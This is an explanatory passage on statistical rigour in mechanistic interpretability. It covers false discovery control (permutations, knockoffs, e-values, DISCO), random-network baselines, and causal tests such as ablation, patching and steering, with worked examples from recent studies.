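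Researchers can estimate how many hits chance would produce by permuting the labels. They keep the activations fixed, shuffle the "failure" and "success" labels among the prompts, and repeat the whole screen. If the real labels give 240 hits and the shuffled ones give 60 on average, roughly a quarter of the real hits are probably false. Because the activations don't change, the shuffled screens have the same correlations between components as the real one.

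The same idea gives a p-value:

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of them that scored at least as high as the real labels. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents would take about 655,000 shuffles. Recording only the highest score from each shuffled screen requires far fewer. If a latent's real score is higher than the highest score from each of 999 shuffled screens, its p-value is 0.001, which already accounts for the number of latents.

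If the model fails more often on maths, shuffling all the labels together breaks the link between maths and failure, so latents that merely respond to maths will look significant. The researcher can avoid this by shuffling the labels separately within each task, which keeps the link.

### Knockoffs

Another approach compares each latent with an artificial copy of itself, called a knockoff. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to SAE latents. The copies have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. They therefore show how well a latent would score if it added no information about the label. The method has four steps:

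1. Generate a copy of every latent. Swapping any of the originals with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged.
2. Train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the originals and the copies together.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of its original's weight. The result is W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) is at most q, and accept every latent with W ≥ t.

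If a latent adds nothing to the others, its weight is equally likely to be larger or smaller than its copy's. The number of strongly negative values of W is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. From the 32,768 latents in one layer, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 0.101, above the target.

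The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which describes SAE latents poorly. For example, the latent with the third-highest W was zero on 95% of the inputs, whereas a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. The originals and copies are therefore not interchangeable, so the true FDR could differ from the target. This way of making copies assumes normality, although *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* claims in one place that the method does not.

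The initial filter is less likely to invalidate the guarantee because it doesn't use the labels. But it discards 98% of the latents, including any that are rarely active. A latent that causes a rare failure could easily be discarded.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim doesn't follow, because the test may have lacked the power to detect some latents that are related to the label. If 300 of the 512 latents were relevant and the method detected 40% of them, it would select 120 real latents, and nine false ones would give the same total of 129. The method can also miss redundant latents, because the L1 penalty may keep only one of them.

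Some of the study's other evidence is also weaker than it looks. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, but a large ratio is unsurprising because he selected them for having a high W. He also interprets the most negative W values as signs of misleading latents, although the method assumes that such values arise by chance. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training sentences. All the results come from one random seed, and a different set of copies could change the selection somewhat. It is still unknown whether knockoffs work for failures in a large model.

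### Evidence that accumulates during a search

The methods described so far work best with a fixed set of components and a fixed amount of data, but a search for failure patterns often has neither. A researcher or a language model looks at some answers, proposes a pattern, tests it on more prompts and decides whether to continue. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will accept more than 5% of the false patterns, because each batch is another chance to get a low p-value by luck.

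An e-value, a measure of evidence, avoids this problem. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the pattern is not real. It is like the money left after starting with $1 and betting at fair odds that the pattern is real. The probability of reaching $20 by luck is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed $1.

A p-value can be converted into an e-value with the formula

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

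where the researcher chooses κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71. E-values from successive batches of new data can be multiplied. Two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 25, and a third with a p-value of 0.5 lowers this to about 18. The product is still a valid e-value even if the researcher decided after each batch whether to run another.

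The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg is called eBH. It accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least

m / (k × q)

With ten patterns and q = 0.1, the limits are 100 for the first, 50 for the second, 33 for the third and 25 for the fourth. If the four largest e-values are 150, 60, 40 and 8, eBH accepts three patterns.

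To see why this controls the FDR, suppose eBH accepts R patterns. Each false one adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Because eBH accepted it, its e-value E is at least m / (R × q), so 1/R is at most q × E / m. E averages at most 1 for a false pattern, so each false pattern adds at most q/m on average. There are at most m false patterns, so the FDR is at most q. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated, so this limit holds under any dependence between the tests, which Benjamini-Hochberg does not guarantee.

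*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies eBH to patterns that language models proposed. Its five tasks include finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding activities for which an image model mostly draws right-handed people. The existing search methods it tries, none of which includes a statistical test, range from asking the model about its own behaviour to having an agent run queries and keep a research log.

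To estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of reported patterns that were false, the researchers tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. Averaged over the tasks, the FDRs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. Results for single tasks varied even more. One method had an FDR of 0.08 on a version of the recipe task, while asking a model when it avoids hedging words such as "perhaps" gave an FDR of 1.00.

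Madras and colleagues then split each method's budget, using half of the queries to search for patterns and half to test the results with eBH. This lowered the average FDR to around the target of 0.1, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. The FDR was still 0.29 for patterns of right-handedness that came from asking the model. They suspect that some of the proposed patterns were too vague to test properly.

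### DISCO

Part of this loss occurs because eBH needs a maximum number of patterns, m, in advance. The recipe task allowed 900 queries in batches of 30, so m = 30. If the search tests only ten patterns, every limit is three times higher than it would be with m = 10. But setting m to the number actually tested would invalidate the proof, because that number may depend on the results.

Madras and colleagues developed DISCO to get around this. It can use the actual number under four conditions:

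- Testing of a pattern stops when its e-value reaches a fixed maximum (50 in the experiments with real models) or after a fixed number of batches (three).
- The program that chooses the next pattern can see only the broad range in which each e-value lies. It can't see the model's answers.
- The p-values of false patterns follow a known distribution.
- The model's answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries.

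The FDR is then at most q × ε + δ. Here, δ is an upper bound on the probability that any false pattern reaches the maximum e-value, and ε is a correction based on the average e-value of false patterns that stay below it. δ averaged about 0.03 in the experiments.

DISCO was compared with several alternatives at a target FDR of 0.1, and all the methods had the same number of queries for each task.

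| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with research log, no test | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Agent with research log and eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch testing and eBH with fixed m | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Accept any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods that guarantee FDR control. Its results average two versions, one that follows the second condition and one that gives the program exact e-values and details of the answers. On the text tasks, the first version found 8.9 true patterns per search and the second found 5.3. Most of the advantage on those tasks therefore came from the version that restricted the program's information.

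DISCO did poorly on one task, in which an image model had to complete the mirror image of a half-drawn pattern. It found only about one true pattern per search, compared with 2.3 for the untested agent. It discovered, for example, that the model correctly completed delicate, branching snowflakes on a white background less than 90% of the time.

The simple rule in the last row of the table did about as well as DISCO, though it has no FDR guarantee. But in simulations where real patterns were rare, the same kind of rule exceeded the target FDR. Screening components is closer to those simulations, because most components probably have nothing to do with a given failure. With 32,768 unrelated latents, accepting every e-value of 10 or more could produce up to about 3,277 false discoveries on average.

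The measured FDRs also depend on the verification step. The same language model proposed the patterns and helped verify them, so an error in how it wrote prompts or graded answers could occur in both steps. Madras and colleagues add that a pattern may not hold for prompts written differently.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents confidence intervals for patching and ablation experiments on components. The intervals stay valid while researchers monitor the results and decide what to test next. In experiments on GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

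### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem. In place of the salmon, it uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods all produced plausible explanations of such networks. In its own demonstration, the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, appear to correlate with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those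 correlations.

Other cases survive correction. In a larger experiment, linear probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 reviews much more accurately than random guessing. But at no layer were they significantly more accurate than the same kind of probe trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

This can happen because a network with random weights still transmits information about its input. A review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn to use that difference.

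Shuffled labels and random networks therefore test different null hypotheses. Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between the input and the label, so the comparison shows whether the activations are related to the label. A random network keeps that connection but has learned nothing, so comparing against it shows whether training made the relationship stronger. The sentiment probes on random networks would pass the shuffled-label test, since their association with the label is real.

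| Comparison | What stays the same | What a significant result means |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activations are related to the label |
| Random weights | The inputs, labels and network design | Training strengthened the relationship |
| One block of layers with random weights | The rest of the network | The learned weights in that block matter |

A researcher could label each prompt by whether the trained model failed on it, then try to predict these labels from the activations of a random network. If this works as well as predicting them from the trained model's activations, the signal may be a simple property of the prompt, such as its length. It would then be weak evidence that any particular neuron in the trained model causes the failure.

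A trained network may use information that a random one would also carry. When probes were tested on identifying parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than those on random copies. The other layers may still carry that information, because much of it is available from the words themselves.

The paper's third experiment used embeddings from a trained network, Pythia-160M, which is a small language model. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random versions was far too large to be due to chance. But most of the geographical information was available before the first layer,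 which a comparison with random guessing would not have shown.

### Real associations that are not causes

Controlling the FDR limits how often researchers mistake chance for an association, but it doesn't show that an association is causal. A neuron that only responds to prompt length, as in the first example, would pass Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and a test with shuffled labels, because its association with failure is real. Collecting more data would make its p-value smaller.

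In a real network studied by Guo and colleagues, the top-ranked latent for "In Turkey, people commonly speak" was one of 39 that passed the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for that task, yet ablating it barely affected the answer. The researchers had applied the correction to tests of association, which don't measure the effect of an ablation. Enkhbayar likewise acknowledges that his method shows association and not causal importance.

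*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case in which even perfect data can't identify the cause. Two nodes, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Telling them apart from an explanation that uses both requires an intervention, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0.

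Interventions also need a correction for multiple tests. If a researcher ablates 100 candidates and none affects the failure, about five will still appear to affect it at a significance threshold of 0.05.

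## How is a candidate component tested causally?

To test a candidate causally, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the value that replaces the component's activation, and the measure of failure. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can often find a combination that makes the candidate seem to matter, so a careful researcher makes them before running the test.

### A test protocol

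Take the neuron from the first example, which is active only on long prompts. A test of it could have five steps:

1. Fix the candidate, the intervention and the outcome measure. Here the researcher will set the neuron to zero at every token and count the answers that fail.
2. Collect held-out prompts, in this case 400 new long ones.
3. Run every prompt with and without the intervention, and hide from the grader which answers are which.
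4. Apply the same intervention to matched random controls, such as 19 other neurons in the same layer that are about as active on these prompts.
5. Check abilities unrelated to the failure, such as answering multiple-choice questions about long documents.

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Failures on 400 long prompts | Right answers to 1,000 questions about documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 160 | 720 |
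| Candidate set to zero | 107 | 714 |
| Control neurons, average | 157 | 718 |
| Control neuron that prevents the most failures | 149 | 709 |

Switching off the candidate prevents a third of the failures, far more than switching off any of the 19 controls. If the candidate were no different from the controls, it would prevent the most failures only 5% of the time. Switching it off slightly reduces performance on the unrelated questions, but no more than switching off one of the controls does.

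The matching matters because most neurons picked at random from the whole network would be less active on these prompts, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. Almost any active neuron would look important next to such controls. The check on other abilities has the same weakness if it uses short questions, because the candidate is inactive on those.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

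Researchers use these three words for the results of particular experiments, not in their strict logical sense. For a component suspected of causing a failure, they mean the following:

| Property | Intervention | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the component's activity on prompts that fail, or replace it with its activity from a successful run | Fewer failures |
| Sufficiency | Add the component's activity on prompts that succeed, by patching or steering | More failures |
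| Specificity | Do the same to matched random controls, and test other abilities | The controls have much less effect, and other abilities survive |

The neuron in the example is necessary for about a third of the failures on long prompts. The test doesn't show whether the neuron is sufficient to cause a failure, because the researcher never activated it on a prompt where the model succeeds.

Some failures may come from too little activity, and then the interventions swap roles. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for SAE latents that are active when Gemma 2 9B solves a maths problem in English but not when it fails the same problem in Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. They amplified these latents in the other language to test sufficiency, and suppressed them in English to test necessity. The percentages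 of 311 problems solved were:

| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected latents amplified | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random latents amplified | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| English, selected latents suppressed | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| English, random latents suppressed | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

The model solved 56.9% of the problems in English without any intervention. The two English rows have three values each because the researchers chose a separate set of latents for each target language.

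The Korean results go in the expected direction on all three properties. In Vietnamese, random latents helped slightly more than the selected ones, so the gain isn't specific to the selected latents. The gain in Thai is three more problems out of 311. Most of the differences could be noise, because the standard error of each accuracy is almost 3 percentage points if we treat the problems as independent, and Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. They also selected the latents using right and wrong answers to the benchmark's own problems, which may have inflated the results.

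### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

An ablation replaces the component's activation with another value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on long prompts, which make up 15% of the log, and 0 on all others. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to 1.5, a value it never has in normal use. If a later layer responds to any value above 1, mean ablation makes that layer respond to every prompt as if it were long. Resampling ablation copies the activation from a randomly chosen prompt, which gives 10 in 15% of cases and 0 in the rest.

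Zero is a normal value for a neuron that is often inactive, but it is unusual for one that is always active and could cause new failures. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling because researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information that matters for a task. Resampling keeps the usual range of activations and breaks only their connection to the current prompt, whereas deleting the component also removes its usual background level, which later layers may rely on.

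The result of resampling varies with the donor prompt, so the researcher needs several donors for each prompt. The choice of donors also affects what the ablation tests. If all the donors are long prompts, the neuron in the example stays at 10 and the ablation does nothing, even if the neuron causes the failures. Each resampled value is normal by itself, but it may not fit with the other activations in the run.

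Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in a single fact, and asked language models which were true. For a component that distinguishes the two statements, the "dose" of an intervention is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the new activation, m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation.

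If a neuron activates at 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then m is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. For the false statement, Δ is 4, and the same ablation gives a dose of +2, twice the normal signal. Zero ablation can therefore reverse a signal on one prompt and strengthen it on another, and averaging over both prompts would hide this.

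### Patching in both directions

Activation patching avoids an arbitrary replacement value by taking one from a second prompt. A patch from a successful run into a failing one may repair the answer, and the opposite patch may break a correct one. The two can give different results if more than one component is involved. Suppose heads A and B are both in a faulty state in the failing run, and the researcher patches only A:

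| When the model fails | Patch A from success into failure | Patch A from failure into success |
|---|---|---|
| If either head is faulty | Still fails | Now fails |
| Only if both heads are faulty | Now succeeds | Still succeeds |

A researcher would miss A in the first row by only trying to repair failures, and in the second by only trying to create them.

A patch usually changes much less than a different prompt would. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answers correctly and rewrote them in ways meant to keep the answer the same. They measured the margin by which the model scores the right option above its closest rival. Rewriting a question changed this margin by 1.15 on average, up or down. They then ran the original question but replaced the model's entire state at the last token, after layer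 54, with the state from the rewritten question. The resulting change in margin still differed from the rewrite's by 0.39 on average, because later layers also use the earlier tokens, which the patch did not change.

### Steering

Steering mainly tests whether a component is sufficient to cause a failure, as in OpenAI's work on persona latents. But it can push activations far outside their normal range, and a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so the natural control is to steer with a random vector of the same length.

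Hu and colleagues used this control on 72 rewritten questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong. They moved the state at the last token halfway towards its value on the original question, which corrected 51% of the answers. Random pushes of the same length corrected 2.8%, so the direction of the push mattered, not just its size. But each question had its own direction, computed from a version that the model answered correctly. The result is good evidence that the network is sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't show that one vector would correct all the failures.

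### When later layers compensate

Later parts of a network can compensate for an ablated one, which McGrath and colleagues named the "Hydra effect" in 2023. McDougall and colleagues later described one component behind it, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When an ablation removes support for that token, the head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that such self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

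Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They describe the compensating components as "counterweights" that always oppose the removed component. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later one always subtracts a fifth of that, for a total of 8. Removing the first neuron lowers the total to 0, a fall of 8 where one might expect 10. The fall is smaller because the later neuron no longer subtracts 2, which can look as if it had added 2 to compensate.

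The researchers tested this on four language models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of its preference for the correct verdict on true and false statements. The researchers changed these neurons by different doses and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions of 68 components changed with the dose, and 52 of these components were counterweights. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.1 in the normal model to +3.9 at a dose far beyond a full swap.

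Straight lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switches on only after damage should show a sudden jump at some dose, so this is fairly strong evidence that the opposition is always present in this task. However, the test covers mainly one kind of judgement and only components whose weights connect them to words for truth or falsity, so other kinds of backup could exist elsewhere.

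Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to a model's activations. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer corrected more. They suggest that steering often needs large additions because the next layer may remove part of what the researcher adds. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the self-repair that others found in that model.

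To check whether an ablation had no effect because later components compensated for it, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding those components at their values from the unmodified run. If the answer changes only when they are held fixed, the candidate was contributing and later components had made up for its removal. The original ablation is still the relevant test for a developer who wants to know whether removing the component would prevent failures, because the deployed model would compensate too.

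### Components that matter only together

Ablating one component at a time also misses heads that back each other up, as in the example used to explain COAR. A simple measure of such dependence is the interaction:

interaction = effect of changing A and B together − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

If the effects are additive, the interaction is 0. For two heads that back each other up completely, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. It is negative when changing either head alone causes most of the damage that changing both would cause.

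In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both positive and negative interactions among attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Testing one candidate at a time would give misleading results for such heads. But testing every combination is impossible, because the model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 10 quintillion sets of 14.

Their method replaces this search with gradient descent. Each component i gets a dial, mᵢ, between 0 (its normal activity) and 1 (its activity on a second prompt). The program adjusts all the dials at once to minimise

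1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × (sum of mᵢ) + λ₂ × (sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ))

The first term falls as the joint effect grows. The second keeps the number of changed components small, and the third pushes each dial toward 0 or 1, since mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is largest when mᵢ = 0.5. The program gradually increases λ₁ and λ₂ until few enough dials remain above 0.5.

Yan and colleagues tested how selected attention heads affect gender bias. One prompt begins "The technician told the customer that she", and the model can continue as though "she" were the customer (the stereotype) or the technician. They replaced the heads' attention patterns with those from the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". They then measured the relative increase in the ratio of the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype to that of the stereotyped one. A score of 0.2 means that this ratio rose by 20%.

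| Model and dataset | Heads changed | Heads with the largest single effects | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, WinoGender | 10% | 0.191 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 Medium, WinoGender | 40% | 0.205 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 40% | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WinoGender | 10% | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WinoBias | 40% | 0.415 | 2.747 |

In the GPT-2 models, the joint search did little better than ranking heads by their separate effects. Its advantage was much larger in Llama on WinoBias, but on WinoGender it did worse than ranking when it could change only 10% of the heads. A greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, slightly outperformed the joint search in GPT-2 Medium but took 357 minutes instead of 1.6.

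Held-out prompts matter even more when a search covers so many combinations, because some set of heads will fit chance patterns in almost any small dataset. Random sets of the same size are too easy a comparison for a set that an optimiser chose. A fairer control would run the same search on prompts with shuffled failure labels, then compare the two sets of heads on new prompts.

### How many outputs a test needs

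Small effects need large tests. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂ in two independent groups, the number of outputs needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If an ablation lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8%, n is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 outputs with the ablation and 3,200 without it.

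| Failure rate without the ablation | With the ablation | Outputs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 40% | 27% | 190 |

The last row shows the neuron from the example. A fall from 10% to 8% means 200 fewer failures in 10,000 answers. Setting the neuron to zero can affect only the 1,500 long prompts, so failures on these would fall from 600 to 400, or from 40% to about 27%. A researcher who tests only prompts on which the neuron is active needs about 190 outputs per condition instead of 3,200.

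Running the same prompts with and without the ablation can also reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the ablation corrects 3% of all answers and spoils 1%, which again lowers failures from 10% to 8%. The other 96% of prompts have the same outcome both times, and about 780 prompts, each run twice, are enough. If the ablation corrects 6% and spoils 4%, the net effect is the same but the test needs about 1,960 prompts. Reusing the same prompts has no advantage if the model's answers are so random that a prompt's outcome in one run doesn't help predict its outcome in the next.

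All these figures assume a single candidate and independent outputs or pairs. They would be higher if the data included repeated answers to the same prompt, or after correcting for tests of many candidates.

### Correcting 13 of 27 failures

Hu and colleagues also tested a single component of Qwen3-32B, fixing the component and the selection rule in advance. That test followed a negative result. They had first chosen components using one set of rewritten questions, then tried to correct the model's answers to others. They averaged the effect over all 244 eligible rewrites, whether or not the model had failed on them. For each of three kinds of rewrite, the confidence interval included zero. The model had failed on only three of the 244, and the intervention corrected none of those failures.

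The earlier data suggested a reason. Restoring the component to its state on the original question helped when the rewrite had made the model less sure of the right answer, but removed the gain when the rewrite had made the model surer. The two effects largely cancelled in the average.

So the researchers instead tested whether the intervention helps on failures. They fixed their choice of component, the output of the attention heads in layer 54 at the last token, and then obtained 250 questions they had not used before. The model answered 220 of these correctly and failed on 27 of the 621 usable rewrites of those 220. For each failure, the researchers took the difference between the component's output on the original question and on the rewrite, and added it while the model processed the rewrite. As controls, they added four random vectors per failure, each matched in length and in the size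 of the resulting output.

The correction rescued 13 of the 27 failures, and the 108 random vectors rescued none. Each failure supplied four of the random vectors, so the 108 trials are not independent. Treating them as independent would put the upper limit on their true rescue rate at about 3%, but with only 27 failures, about 11% is safer. The correction's 48% rescue rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 66% even if we ignore that the failures came from only 21 questions. Its advantage over random vectors is still too large for chance to explain.

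Hu and colleagues do not call the intervention generally beneficial. Across all 621 rewrites, the average effects were small and their confidence intervals again included zero. Each kind of rewrite also had only 6 to 11 failures, fewer than the 20 the researchers had set as the minimum for a firm interpretation.

They also found a case in which the correction caused an error. After they reordered the options so that the right answer moved from D to B, the model answered correctly, but restoring the component to its old state made it choose D. The component's output evidently carried information about the answer's letter, so some of the successful corrections might have worked by supplying that letter.

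Another experiment tested this with all four orders of the options. The correction now came from the original question with its options in the same order, and the controls included vectors from other questions with the same correct letter.

| Vector added | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Difference from the same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
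| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

The letter alone therefore explains few of the rescues. However, this experiment reused the earlier rewrites, and the correction always needs a version of the question that the model already answers correctly. For these reasons, the correction is a useful test of where the failure passes through the network but not yet a way to repair it.

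### Latents for ungrammatical sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether models have sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 grammatical phenomena such as subject-verb agreement. In six models, they set the latents that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences to zero, then did the same to an equal number of random latents for comparison. They also kept the autoencoder in place during the unmodified runs, so its reconstruction errors could not explain the difference between those runs and the modified ones.

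If the selected latents detect bad grammar, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones unchanged, and shift relative probability toward the ungrammatical sentence in each pair. The six models and 13 phenomena give 78 combinations.

| Prediction | Combinations that passed with the required statistical test |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences become more probable | 59 |
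| Grammatical sentences stay about the same | 12 |
| The effect favours ungrammatical sentences | 15 |
| All three, in the same layer | 1 |

The only success was in GPT-2. The subject–verb agreement test in the same model shows the usual failure. Removing the selected latents raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while removing random latents lowered it by 0.02. Removing the selected latents also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so they mostly affect sentences in general. Without the other two predictions, they would have looked like a grammar detector.

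Even the 59 passes may be weaker evidence than they seem, because Hardy and Padó matched the random latents to the selected ones in number but not in activity. The selected latents had to be active on these sentences to score well, while many of the random ones may have been barely active.

The other two criteria are sometimes too strict. The study counts grammatical sentences as stable only if the change from removing the selected latents is below 0.05 and does not differ significantly from the change from removing random ones. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, the change was 0.016 with the selected latents removed and 0.029 with random ones removed. The selected latents failed because this difference was significant, even though removing them had the smaller effect. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable change and test whether the effect is smaller than that.

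The formula for the third prediction compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after the ablation, rather than how much each changed. For sentences with ellipsis (omitted words), removing the latents raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.38 and of the grammatical ones by 0.29, which is the predicted pattern. These latents still failed the test because the grammatical sentences remained more probable.

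The hypothesis would probably fail even if this formula were corrected. Without the third prediction, only 7 of the 78 combinations satisfy the other two in the same layer. Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have picked the wrong latents, that the autoencoders may have merged the right ones with others, or that the relevant activity may be spread over several layers. Their experiment ablated one layer at a time, so it could not detect a mechanism in which other layers compensate for the ablated one.

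## Do components that predict a failure also cause it?

A component can predict a failure very well and still have little or no effect on it. One well-documented case concerns hallucination, in which a language model gives a fluent but false answer. In December 2025, researchers reported that a tiny set of neurons predicted hallucination and seemed to control related behaviour. Two other groups retested the claim in 2026, with different results.

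### How researchers found the H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model short-answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without saying that it didn't know. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that contained the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

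The neurons they studied are inside each layer's feed-forward block, which expands the incoming vector into a much longer one and then combines the entries again. Each neuron adds a vector to the block's output, namely its activation times a fixed set of output weights. The researchers measured a neuron's contribution with a score called CETT:

CETT = ‖a × w‖ / ‖h‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its output weight vector and h is the block's whole output. If a is 3, the length of w is 0.2 and the length of h is 12, the score is 3 × 0.2 / 12 = 0.05.

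They averaged these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens in each response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else, with an L1 penalty so that it kept only a few neurons. This comparison makes the regression less likely to select neurons that are active on any answer or throughout any hallucinated response. The neurons with positive weights became the "H-Neurons". They make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in the six models tested, or about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B.

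The researchers tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets: NQ-Open (web searches), BioASQ (biomedicine) and questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The table gives the percentage of responses classified correctly. The figures in brackets are the results for an equal number of random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
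|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

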